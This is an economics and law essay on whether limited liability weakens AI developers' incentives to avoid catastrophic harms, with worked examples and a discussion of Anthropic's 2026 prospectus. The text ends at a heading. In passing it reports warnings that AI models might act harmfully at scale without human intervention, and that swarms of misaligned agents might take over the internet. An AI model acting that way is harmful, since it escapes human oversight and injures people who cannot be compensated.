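# Limited liability and AI developers' incentive to take catastrophic risks

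## Jensen and Meckling's argument and its extension to accident victims

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's unpaid debts or damages. Someone who buys $100 of shares can lose only that $100. Defenders say the rule lets companies raise capital from thousands of strangers. But owners who keep all the gains from a gamble and bear only part of its losses may prefer a gamble that leaves society as a whole worse off. Economists made this argument about companies that borrow money, and legal scholars developed a parallel one about companies that injure people. Some writers now use it to explain why AI developers might give too little weight to catastrophes whose damages would exceed the company's value.

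The standard statement of the borrowing case comes from Michael Jensen and William Meckling, two economists at the University of Rochester. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, asked, among other things, why no one builds a large company by putting in a little of their own money and borrowing the rest. They answered that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had $10,000 at stake, because the entrepreneur would have a strong incentive to gamble. The paper became one of the most cited in economics and finance, and Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling’s definition*, traces its equally deep influence on law schools.

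The argument uses three terms. Debt is a lender's claim to a fixed sum. Equity is the owners' claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its debts. Agency cost is the cost of relying on someone whose interests differ from your own. Jensen and Meckling define it as the sum of what you spend monitoring that person, what they spend on guarantees of good behaviour ("bonding"), and the value still lost because their decisions are not the ones you would have wanted. Here the lender relies on the owner, who makes the decisions.

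### The 1976 model

The model has one owner-manager, no taxes and two projects that cost the same, of which the owner can take only one. If the owner chooses a project before selling claims on the company, buyers can see which project they are funding, and the owner has no reason to pick the less valuable one. The owner can gain from picking the less valuable project only by borrowing first and choosing later.

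To show why the order matters, Jensen and Meckling used an idea from Fischer Black and Myron Scholes, who had published a formula for pricing options three years earlier. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. Shareholders in an indebted company hold something very like a call option on the company. When the debt falls due, they can pay the lenders and keep the company, or leave it to the lenders. They will pay if the company is worth more than the debt. If it is worth less, they lose only their stake, however large the shortfall. A wider spread of outcomes therefore helps them, because it makes the good outcomes better without increasing what they lose in the bad ones.

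Jensen and Meckling first compare two projects with the same total value but different variance. Equity is worth more under the riskier project, so debt must be worth less by the same amount. Choosing the riskier project therefore moves wealth from the lender to the owner.

Then they let the riskier project be the worse one. Write S for the value of the equity, B for the value of the debt and V for the whole firm, with subscripts for the two projects. Since V = S + B in each case, subtraction gives

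S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

The left side is what the owner gains by switching from project 1 to project 2. On the right, B₁ − B₂ is the wealth that the switch takes from the lenders, and V₁ − V₂ is the value that it destroys. The owner comes out ahead whenever the taking exceeds the destruction. (Jensen and Meckling warn that the option-pricing formulas do not strictly apply once the financing affects the firm's value. The identity is plain accounting and survives.)

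In an illustrative example, which is not Jensen and Meckling's, the company owes 80. Project 1 pays 100 for certain, and project 2 pays 180 or nothing with equal chance. For simplicity, there is no interest and each claim is valued at its average payoff.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity (S) | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Debt (B) | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Whole firm (V) | 100 | 90 | −10 |

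If project 2 succeeds, the lenders get their 80 and the owner keeps 100. If it fails, both get nothing. On average, the owner gains 30 by choosing project 2, which is the 40 the lenders lose minus the 10 fall in total expected value. An owner without debts would compare 100 with 90 and take project 1. An owner who owes 80 gains from any even-odds bet with a prize above 120, and so can prefer a project worth barely more than 60 to one worth 100.

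The owner gains from switching to project 2 only because of limited liability. If the owner had to cover any shortfall out of personal savings, failure would cost the owner 80. The stake in project 2 would then be worth only 10 on average (half of 100, less half of 80), compared with 20 for project 1, so the owner would stay with project 1.

Eugene Fama and Merton Miller had published a numerical example of the conflict in 1972, and Jensen and Meckling did not claim to have discovered it. Fama and Miller added that such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice, but Jensen and Meckling thought that was an empirical question that nobody could dismiss so easily.

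### Lenders who see it coming

The example so far assumes a naive lender, who pays 80 for a claim that turns out to be worth 40. Short retellings tend to stop there, but Jensen and Meckling also considered a lender who anticipates the switch, which changes who bears the loss.

A lender who knows that the owner can switch will expect the owner to do so and pay only 40 for the promise of 80. The owner then has 40 in cash and equity worth 50, for a total of 90. If the owner could commit to project 1, they would have 80 in cash and equity worth 20, for a total of 100. The lender breaks even in both cases, so the owner bears the whole loss of 10.

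An owner who bears the loss has reason to reduce it. If the owner can spend 4 to guarantee that the firm will take project 1, lenders will pay the full 80 for the debt, and the owner ends up with 96. If the loan contract instead includes a covenant, a clause that lets the lenders block project 2, and enforcing it costs them 2, they will pay 78 and the owner ends up with 98. Any safeguard that costs less than 10 is better than none, and the owner will want the cheapest. This is how Jensen and Meckling explain why bond contracts restrict dividends and further borrowing, and why managers voluntarily provide audited accounts. They did not think covenants could protect lenders completely, because that would take clauses so detailed that the lenders would practically be running the company.

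The 1976 result is narrower than its reputation suggests. Risk shifting (choosing a riskier project because others bear part of its losses) wastes value, but lenders with accurate expectations do not lose from it on average, because they charge for it in advance. Jensen and Meckling say much the same about limited liability in general. It does not remove the risk of failure; "it merely shifts it" to creditors, who accept it in return for higher interest.

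### Why the correction fails for accident victims

A lender is a voluntary creditor who chose to deal with the company and could set terms in advance. A family whose well a chemical plant has poisoned may also become a creditor once a court awards damages, but an involuntary one, because they never agreed to the risk or priced it. Their claim is in effect a debt for which the company never received a loan. There is therefore no loan price to fall when the owner picks the riskier project, and no contract in which to write a covenant, so the owner keeps any value that the project takes from the family.

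The extension to accident victims came later, as Jensen and Meckling's 1976 model of debt includes only owners and lenders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, reached it through the economics of accident law rather than directly from that model, and credits Guido Calabresi and J. S. Summers with earlier versions of some of the points. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also count William Landes and Richard Posner among the first to analyse the problem. An injurer is judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell's basic observation is that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000.

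In Shavell's model, an injurer with assets y spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm L. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, meaning a duty to pay for harm caused even if reasonable care was taken, a risk-neutral injurer who cannot pay in full minimises x + p(x)y instead. Because y is smaller than L, extra care reduces the injurer's expected payment by less than it reduces expected harm. Shavell proves that care rises with assets and drops to zero when assets are low enough. Suppose, for illustration, that his $100,000 accident has a one-in-ten chance of happening. A $5,000 precaution that removed the risk would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, but an injurer with $30,000 in assets would not pay for it because it would reduce their expected payment by only $3,000.

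The same gap distorts a company's decision about whether to do something dangerous at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose. Within the model, the size of the harm stops mattering to the owners once it exceeds the company's assets, y, so they treat an accident that costs ten times y the same as one that costs a thousand times y.

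The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where injurers pay only if they took less than due care. Taking due care then removes their liability entirely instead of just making it less likely. This stronger incentive leads some injurers to take due care even though they could not pay for the whole harm, but those with few enough assets still will not.

The injurer in Shavell's model can be an individual or a company. For a company, limited liability means that y includes only the company's assets, not its shareholders' houses and savings. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman make this central to their case in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). (A tort is a wrong, such as a negligent injury, for which the victim can sue without any contract.) In their simplest example, a company with one rich shareholder spends the right amount on safety if the shareholder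 is fully liable, but too little if liability is limited. Under limited liability, the company can also be a good investment even though its value to society is negative, so too much money flows into hazardous industries.

Hansmann and Kraakman also connect the accident argument to the argument about debt, citing Jensen and Meckling on the agency costs of borrowing. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders collect before accident victims do, and the victims share what is left with the ordinary creditors. A company with assets of 100 and secured debts of 80 therefore has at most 20 for the people it injures. Further borrowing reduces what victims can collect, and a well-secured lender has little reason to charge extra for a risk that others bear.

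### Should limited liability cover torts?

The dispute is about limited liability towards accident victims, and hardly anyone in it objects to limited liability towards lenders. Simkovic (2018) notes in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* that for lenders it is only a default, which the parties can agree to change. Small firms often do so when a bank insists on the owner's personal guarantee.

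The best-known defence of limited liability is *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985), by Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor. They argue that shareholders with unlimited liability would have to monitor the managers and one another, since the poorer the other shareholders were, the more of the company's liabilities each might have to pay. Shares would have no single market price, because a share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one. Spreading savings over many companies would become dangerous, because investing in any one of them could cost a shareholder everything they owned.

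They call the problem with involuntary creditors "a real cost of limited liability" but argue that insurance makes it smaller than critics suppose. Shareholders can spread their risks, but managers have one job each and will want extra pay to work for a company that a lawsuit could bankrupt, so insurance can be cheaper for the company than the extra pay. The insurer is a voluntary creditor who charges more for more danger, so an insured company pays for risks that accident victims could not charge it for. This argument depends on companies buying enough cover, and Shavell gives a reason to doubt that they will. If an injurer with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that he would never have borne.

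An underwriter at Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that its standard policies for businesses outside the Fortune 500 mostly capped coverage at between $300,000 and $1 million per accident, and that only about one insured firm in forty carried additional cover of $5 million or more. Hansmann and Kraakman answered the worries about share markets by proposing a different liability rule, under which each shareholder owes only a proportionate part of the unpaid damages. If a hotel fire leaves $200 million unpaid, an investor with 5 percent of the hotel company owes $10 million, however poor the other owners are. This rule removes most of the reason to monitor other shareholders. They concluded cautiously that there may be no persuasive reason to limit liability for torts, that the answer depends on facts that are hard to establish, and that the burden of proof now lies with the defenders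 of limited liability.

Easterbrook and Fischel argue that if wider shareholder liability were worth having, companies would have offered it by contract, and large ones mostly have not. This argument seems to deserve less weight than they give it. The lack of such contracts is decent evidence about lenders but little evidence about victims, who are not parties to them.

LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability* (2026), grants that Easterbrook and Fischel were right about the form of unlimited liability in which any shareholder might owe the whole bill, but he concedes little else to them. He points out that stock markets worked before limited liability was universal, and that attracting capital is no achievement if investors come because someone else pays for the accidents. He acknowledges, however, that proportionate liability has problems too, because collecting from the owners of one large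 company could take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, and foreign entities beyond the reach of American courts would hold some shares. Hansmann and Kraakman themselves had worried about owners who hide their assets, or who sell dangerous businesses to people with little to lose.

The practical harm from limited liability is much less clear than the theory. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found unusually fast growth in the number of small firms in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980 and attributed it to companies avoiding liability. The study did not separate independent firms from subsidiaries. The bankruptcy of the asbestos maker Johns-Manville is a more direct case. It left a $1.7 billion trust for victims, which ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. LoPucki attributes to Simkovic an estimate that business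 owners pushed $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto others in 2017, about a fifth of American GDP. But Simkovic's own introduction gives a range of 5 to 20 percent for known negative externalities, with industrial pollution as the leading example. These estimates don't measure how much of the harm a different liability rule would prevent.

The two sides disagree less about very large harms. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that when potential losses are extreme, a company may find it cheaper to pay its managers for the risk of bankruptcy and keep little capital in the business than to insure. They add that insurers exclude very large losses and may refuse risks likely to strike many customers at once. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability is most likely to make a dangerous firm too big as well as too careless when there is a small chance of damages far beyond the company's value,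 as at Bhopal. LoPucki expects new technologies to make such cases more common, and he lists artificial intelligence first.

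## The case that limited liability leads AI developers to take too much risk

Writers who apply this argument to AI mostly start from the version about accident victims rather than the one about lenders. In 2026, Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, imagined someone using a new Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. He put Anthropic's worth at $800 billion, so a judgment for the full amount would be about six times the company's value. He concluded that companies have little incentive to avoid such catastrophes if avoiding them costs real money now. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes the passage and accepts all of it except the word "little", because a company that could lose $800 billion has a large incentive, though a much smaller one than society would want.

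The law professor Gabriel Weil had made a similar case in the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He calls some harms "practically non-compensable", because extinction would leave nobody to sue and a lesser disaster might stop the courts from working. Even if the courts survived, an accident that killed a million people could bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damages unpaid. Weil concedes that people who destroy the world also kill themselves, but says they do not give the other eight billion deaths the same weight as their own. He wants developers to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world".

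Friedman (2025) writes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that a developer's liability is "effectively capped at their ability to pay". He compares that ability with the cost of past disasters, such as $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States alone. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so it could pay for a disaster as expensive as Katrina but not one as expensive as the pandemic.

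LoPucki makes the strongest version of this argument. No general law makes an American company hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance, so in his words, "For entity owners, tort liability is optional." He predicts that companies deploying new and dangerous technologies will, by design, own almost nothing that victims could collect. This prediction fits a thinly funded subsidiary much better than it fits the leading AI developers, which are among the most valuable companies in the world. For them, limited liability matters mainly for tail risks (small chances of very large losses).

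*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) makes the narrower claim that developers are judgment-proof "to an extent". Trout expects liability beyond roughly $200 billion mostly to make developers do less, rather than take more care in what they do. The largest developers already have more than that to lose. If Trout is right, limited liability now distorts their decisions about whether to release a dangerous model more than it distorts their spending on making the model safe. A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, discusses harms too large for private insurers.

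### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a company worth $500 billion can release a new model. There is a 99 percent chance that the release adds $50 billion to the company's value, and a 1 percent chance that the model causes $10 trillion in damage, in which case the company gains nothing and owes the full amount.

With limited liability, the owners have a 99 percent chance of gaining $50 billion, worth $49.5 billion on average, and a 1 percent chance of losing their $500 billion, which costs them $5 billion on average. They expect to gain $44.5 billion, so they release the model. If they had to pay for all the damage, the expected cost would be $100 billion and they would expect to lose $50.5 billion. The $95 billion difference is the expected harm that the release imposes on other people.

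More generally, if G is the gain, W the company's worth, D the damage and p the probability of catastrophe, the owners expect to profit when (1 − p)G is greater than p times the smaller of W and D. When the damage exceeds the company's worth, they therefore accept any probability below G/(G + W). If all the harm is counted, the risk is worth taking only when the probability is below G/(G + D).

| Damage | Highest probability the owners accept | Break-even with all harm counted |
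|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 33% | 33% |
| $500 billion | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| $1 trillion | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| $10 trillion | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| $100 trillion | 9.1% | 0.05% |

Limited liability makes no difference for damage up to $500 billion. Beyond that, the owners' threshold stays at about 9.1 percent because further damage costs them nothing.

The example counts only the company's gain as a benefit to society, which understates the value of a useful model because users may benefit by far more than they pay. But to justify a 9.1 percent chance of $10 trillion in damage, the release would have to be worth $1 trillion in total, twenty times what the company earns from it. The example also assumes that a court would hold the developer responsible for all the damage. If the owners doubt that, they have even less reason to hold back.

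Limited liability also reduces the owners' incentive to take precautions. They would pay up to $5.5 billion to remove the 1 percent risk, because removing it would raise their expected gain by that amount, but it would be worth $100.5 billion to society as a whole. They would pay nothing for a safeguard that cut the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion without changing its probability, because they would lose their $500 billion either way.

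Baker tries to estimate how much this would change safety spending. He takes Ball's $800 billion company and gives the $5 trillion catastrophe a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the expected harm is $500 million. He then assumes that half of the company's value is goodwill, which would disappear in a bankruptcy, and caps its loss at $400 billion, which makes its expected loss $40 million. This seems to be a mistake, because the owners of a bankrupt company lose the whole $800 billion, even if victims could collect only $400 billion. The expected loss should be $80 million.

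Baker's more interesting result survives the correction. He assumes that each further dollar spent on safety removes less risk than the one before, so a company with too little incentive still buys the cheapest ways to reduce risk. On his original figures, the company's incentive is less than a twelfth as strong as it should be, but it would spend $13.3 million, more than a third of the $35.2 million that society would want. (With an expected loss of $80 million, the company would spend about $19 million.) The precautions it skips still matter, because on the original figures skipping them leaves more than twelve times as much expected harm as society would choose.

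Underestimating the danger can add to the problem. Trout expects the most successful developers to be the ones that underestimate it most, since they hold back least. In the worked example, a developer with limited liability releases the model even if it correctly estimates the 1 percent risk. With full liability, it would release the model only if it thought the risk was at most about half its true size.

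### Lenders, victims and taxpayers

In the example, the owners lose $500 billion and other people bear the remaining $9.5 trillion. Suppose the company had also borrowed $100 billion and held $100 billion more in assets, leaving its owners' stake at $500 billion. If all its assets kept their value, victims and unsecured lenders would divide $600 billion in proportion to what the company owed them. The lenders would recover about $6 billion and lose $94 billion. The victims would receive $594 billion and still have $9.4 trillion in uncompensated losses.

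The lenders' loss is about 1 percent of the damage. Unlike the victims, they can charge for the risk of this loss in advance, as in Jensen and Meckling's model. Secured lenders might lose nothing, and the victims would then collect even less.

Developers' finances make the lenders' part even smaller. Anthropic has published the fullest recent accounts, because it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put its value at $1.5 trillion at the offering price. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion, even though the shares had risen to $97. The higher figure apparently includes shares that employees and others have a right to but do not yet hold. In the example's gamble, a company worth $1.3 trillion would accept a probability of up to 3.7 percent, which is well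 below 9.1 percent but still more than seven times the break-even.

Most of the money behind Anthropic is equity. Mowshowitz reports that the company has raised $141 billion in total, and that investors have in effect already converted the notes behind its $80 billion paper loss for the first half of 2026 into shares. One large exception is that the chipmaker Broadcom has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent for chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the 9 percent rate rises to 13 percent for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Broadcom is doing what Jensen and Meckling expect of a lender. But the 9 percent also has to cover the risk of ordinary business failure, so nobody can tell from it how much, if anything, Broadcom charges for the risk of a catastrophe.

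Anthropic's long-term commitments are much larger than its debts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion by early November, nearly all for computing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. These commitments are not loans, so if Anthropic collapsed, its suppliers would still have their chips and data centres. They could rent them to someone else and would lose much less than $895 billion.

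Anthropic's compute commitments could still affect its willingness to take risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A fall in demand could therefore quickly wipe out much of the shareholders' value. In the worked example, owners whose company had fallen in value to $50 billion would accept a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in return for the same $50 billion gain. So the lenders' version of the argument matters little for a prosperous developer funded by equity but could matter a lot for a failing one. Some of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Amazon, are also shareholders, so they have reason to care about more than getting paid.

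If the government compensates victims after a disaster and lets the company fail, the loss moves from the victims to taxpayers. The owners still lose $500 billion, so they face the same choice as before. If the government rescues the company, the owners lose less. In the example, a rescue that preserved half of their stake would raise the highest probability of disaster they would accept from 9.1 percent to 16.7 percent. Lenders who expected a rescue would also have less reason to charge for the risk.

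Friedman has already outlined a case for rescuing a developer that causes a catastrophe. He suggests that such a company might be close to a major safety breakthrough, and that its collapse might hand its staff and technology to less scrupulous rivals or to foreign competitors. If investors find that convincing, they may count on a rescue. There is little sign so far that they do, and it would be odd to bet on a rescue of Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risks in the company's prospectus include possible nationalisation and an unresolved legal fight with the Pentagon. A government that took the company over might pay shareholders very little.

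### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic makes several of these points in its prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026. In passages Nolan quotes, it tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own models might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. It adds that covering a catastrophic incident may be beyond the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also questions whether insurers have the expertise. Anthropic says only that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

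Companies list many dangers in a prospectus partly so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding the risks. The warnings therefore do not show that Anthropic would take the gamble in the worked example. But they do weaken Easterbrook and Fischel's best answer to the problem, that insurers would charge companies for the dangers they impose on strangers. Weil told AXRP that liability policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion. That is a thousandth of the damage in the example, and a company worth $500 billion could pay it without an insurer.

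Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurers did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A catastrophe could cost much more. Anthropic has also promised to cover some parties' losses without limit, and after a catastrophe their claims could compete with the victims' claims.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus says little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law calls for a focus on risks to investors, but the complaint fits the economic argument well because investors, unlike bystanders, can price the risks they read about.

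The worked example assumes that whoever runs the company acts for its owners. Anthropic's structure complicates this assumption. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The directors could therefore turn down a gamble worth $44.5 billion to shareholders without breaching their legal duties. But this structure does not add to the money available for victims, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

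### Evidence from other industries

No AI developer has yet caused a loss large enough to test the argument, so the evidence comes from industries with more ordinary accidents.

Ringleb and Wiggins's *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), which Hansmann and Kraakman cite, concerns dangers that take years to show up, such as cancers from chemicals at work. A small company can pay out its profits for decades and have nothing left by the time its workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins compared each industry's growth in small firms with its workers' exposure to hazardous substances, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent. The comparison is suggestive, but hazardous industries could have gained small firms for other reasons, and the study did not measure whether those firms were less careful.

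This result carries over poorly to companies that train the largest models, because a developer with $895 billion in computing commitments cannot easily split itself into small firms with nothing to lose. It seems more relevant to businesses further down the supply chain. In his interview with AXRP, Weil discusses a case in which one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third puts it to use. If the last step were the riskiest, a small company with few assets could take it. In most American states, victims could try to collect the full amount from any company a court held responsible. That would make the manoeuvre less useful, but only if the court also held the original developer responsible.

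Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) has a better design because it studies the effect of a change in the law. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the conditions under which a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. Some federal appeals courts had been harsher on parents than others, so the ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Emissions from plants whose parents gained protection rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. The owners of these plants had invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, as Shavell's model predicts, and the plants did not seem to be producing more.

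This is good evidence that companies take less care when the law protects their owners from having to pay for the harm. It is also relevant to developers that belong to larger groups, as xAI does to SpaceX, since a parent could try to leave the liabilities with the subsidiary. But the 5 to 9 percent figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI. The plants released measurable amounts of pollution every year, which regulators recorded. A developer deciding on a release has to guess the probability of something that has never happened, and may lose the entire company if it guesses wrong.

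## The case that other causes matter more

Cristian Trout used to present judgment-proofness as the main reason AI developers would be careless. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), he still expects them to take too little care over catastrophic risks, but he now mainly blames competition, the economics of safety research and overconfidence. He says this conclusion surprised him.

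Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products but did not fund the paper. The company would presumably welcome the compulsory insurance he recommends. But his paper plays down judgment-proofness, which is the textbook argument for compulsory insurance, and someone who only wanted to sell policies would have had little reason to do that.

### The $20 billion test

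Trout asks whether each developer could pay $20 billion in damages, a figure based on what insurers could cover rather than what a catastrophe might cost. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear plants, are in the low billions of dollars, and he thinks no company has more than $20 billion of coverage in total. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital, which has to back all their policies.

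Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pass the test easily, with net assets in the hundreds of billions and market values above a trillion. Trout thought a $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, whose annual revenues were then about $30 million and $100 million. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money if the disaster did not scare investors away. He considered xAI safer, partly because of Elon Musk's personal fortune. That seems too generous, because under limited liability Musk would not have to use his own money to compensate victims.

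Anthropic now passes too. Trout put its value at about $60 billion, and by November 2026 it was worth more than twenty times that. The $131 billion it had on hand in October would cover the bill six times. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which is much richer, but a parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiary's damages.

Passing the test shows very little about a company's incentives when losses could reach the trillions. The $500 billion company in the worked example passes, yet its owners would accept up to a 9.1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion in damage. That much damage is 500 times Trout's $20 billion figure and about nine times the surplus of the whole American industry. Trout does establish that $20 billion of insurance would add little to what the largest developers already stand to lose. He thinks neither Musk nor OpenAI's Sam Altman would behave much differently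 if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He is probably right, but $80 billion is less than 1 percent of $10 trillion.

Some plausible disasters fall between these figures. In September, Anthropic's chief executive warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic is worth more than that, so its owners would bear most of the cost if courts held it responsible. Any carelessness about a disaster of this size would therefore have to come mostly from Trout's other causes. But Amodei also expected the possible damage to keep growing.

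### The survival motive

In Shavell's model, an injurer can lose only their current assets. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric's *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017) adds that the owners of an insolvent company also lose its future profits. Those profits give the company a reason to avoid insolvency (a survival motive).

Suppose that victims could collect only $100 billion of the company's $500 billion value, and that the other $400 billion is the value of future profits. Owners who cared only about the $100 billion would accept up to a 33 percent chance of catastrophe in return for a $50 billion gain. The owners in the worked example accept only up to 9.1 percent because they would also lose the future profits. The example therefore already includes the survival motive as far as liability is concerned.

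Fear of liability can also make a company too careful. If a $120 billion judgment would destroy this company, a 1 percent chance of one costs the owners $5 billion on average, although the expected harm is only $1.2 billion. A company with such good prospects might be able to borrow the money and survive, however. And when the damage is larger than everything the owners have to lose, as in the $10 trillion case, they still have too little reason to be careful.

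A company can also become insolvent because it earns too little. Spending on care makes a ruinous court judgment less likely but leaves less money to survive a bad year. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, as Trout describes it, companies can take more care than is efficient when liability is the main threat to their survival, but when low profits are the main threat, they take less than is efficient, and even less than the simple judgment-proof model predicts.

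Suppose a precaution would remove the 1 percent risk in the worked example and its only drawback were delay. If the delay made the company two percentage points more likely to fail, it would cost the owners about $10 billion on average. Removing the risk is worth only $5.5 billion to them, so they would refuse, even though it is worth $100.5 billion to society.

Trout thinks many AI startups are in this position, because falling behind is a more immediate threat to them than a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen. This is less true of Anthropic than in 2025, though its computing commitments mean that a fall in demand could still bankrupt it. Evans and Gilpatric's model may also fit AI developers imperfectly. They assume that profits cluster around one likely value, but acknowledge that a company launching a major new product may instead either succeed or fail. In that case, the company's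 level of care may rise and fall as it gets richer.

### Do struggling companies take more risk?

Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that having few assets can also encourage care, because victims cannot collect money that an injurer has already spent on safety. Someone with assets y who spends x on care has only y − x left to lose, so they minimise x + p(x)(y − x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Each dollar spent on care reduces what they would lose in an accident by a dollar, so its effective price is only 1 − p(x). This discount can lead to too much care. It is ten cents on the dollar when the chance of an accident is one in ten, but only a hundredth of a cent when the chance is one in 10,000. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the effect matters less when accidents are unlikely, so it does little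 to prevent rare catastrophes.

Studies disagree about whether companies take more risk when they are in financial trouble. Uncertainty usually makes companies put off investments, but Assaf Eisdorfer's *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (2008) found in 40 years of data that distressed companies invested more when uncertainty was high, and that these investments created less value. This is what Jensen and Meckling's argument predicts. Erik Gilje's *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016) found the opposite among oil and gas companies, which took less investment risk as they approached distress. The reduction was largest among companies with bank loans or debt due soon, which suggests that lenders were limiting their risk-taking.

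Accident victims have no such influence over a company, so studies of pollution are more relevant. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that American companies had more spills after their finances worsened and fewer after they improved. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed about 350 companies that went bankrupt. The rate at which they released water pollution above their permitted limits rose by 50 percent as they approached bankruptcy, then returned to its earlier level once they had filed. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024) found that oil and gas companies also polluted more intensively as they became more financially distressed, and interpreted this as something like a taste for risk.

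These results fit the limited liability argument, but a company short of cash may skip maintenance simply because it cannot afford it. Filing for bankruptcy suspends most debt payments, which frees money for repairs. This would explain Ohlrogge's pattern without any gambling. In either case, the findings give more reason to worry about a failing AI developer than a prosperous one.

### Would the fear of extinction be enough?

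Limited liability would not protect a developer's owners from a catastrophe that killed everyone. In the worked example, the owners expect to gain $44.5 billion from a release that has a 1 percent chance of causing disaster. If the disaster would kill them too, they would refuse the release only if they valued this further loss at more than $4.45 trillion in total, because a 1 percent chance of losing that much cancels the expected gain.

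Whether shareholders would take the risk depends on how the shares are divided. If the chance of death is 1 percent, an investor with $500,000 of shares, who expects to gain $44,500, should refuse if they value their life at more than $4.45 million. Economists commonly value a life at around $10 million when assessing small risks of death, so most such investors probably should refuse. A founder with 2 percent of the company expects to gain $890 million, and should refuse only if they value their life at more than $89 billion. On paper, then, the fear of extinction has the least effect on the people most likely to make the decision. But someone who is already a billionaire may have little use for another $890 million, and many founders would surely refuse a 1 percent chance of death for that amount.

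This argument covers only catastrophes that would kill the owners, not, for example, a cyberattack that costs $10 trillion and leaves them alive. It also works only if holding back would make the owners safer, which it might not if a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway.

### Polborn's model of a race

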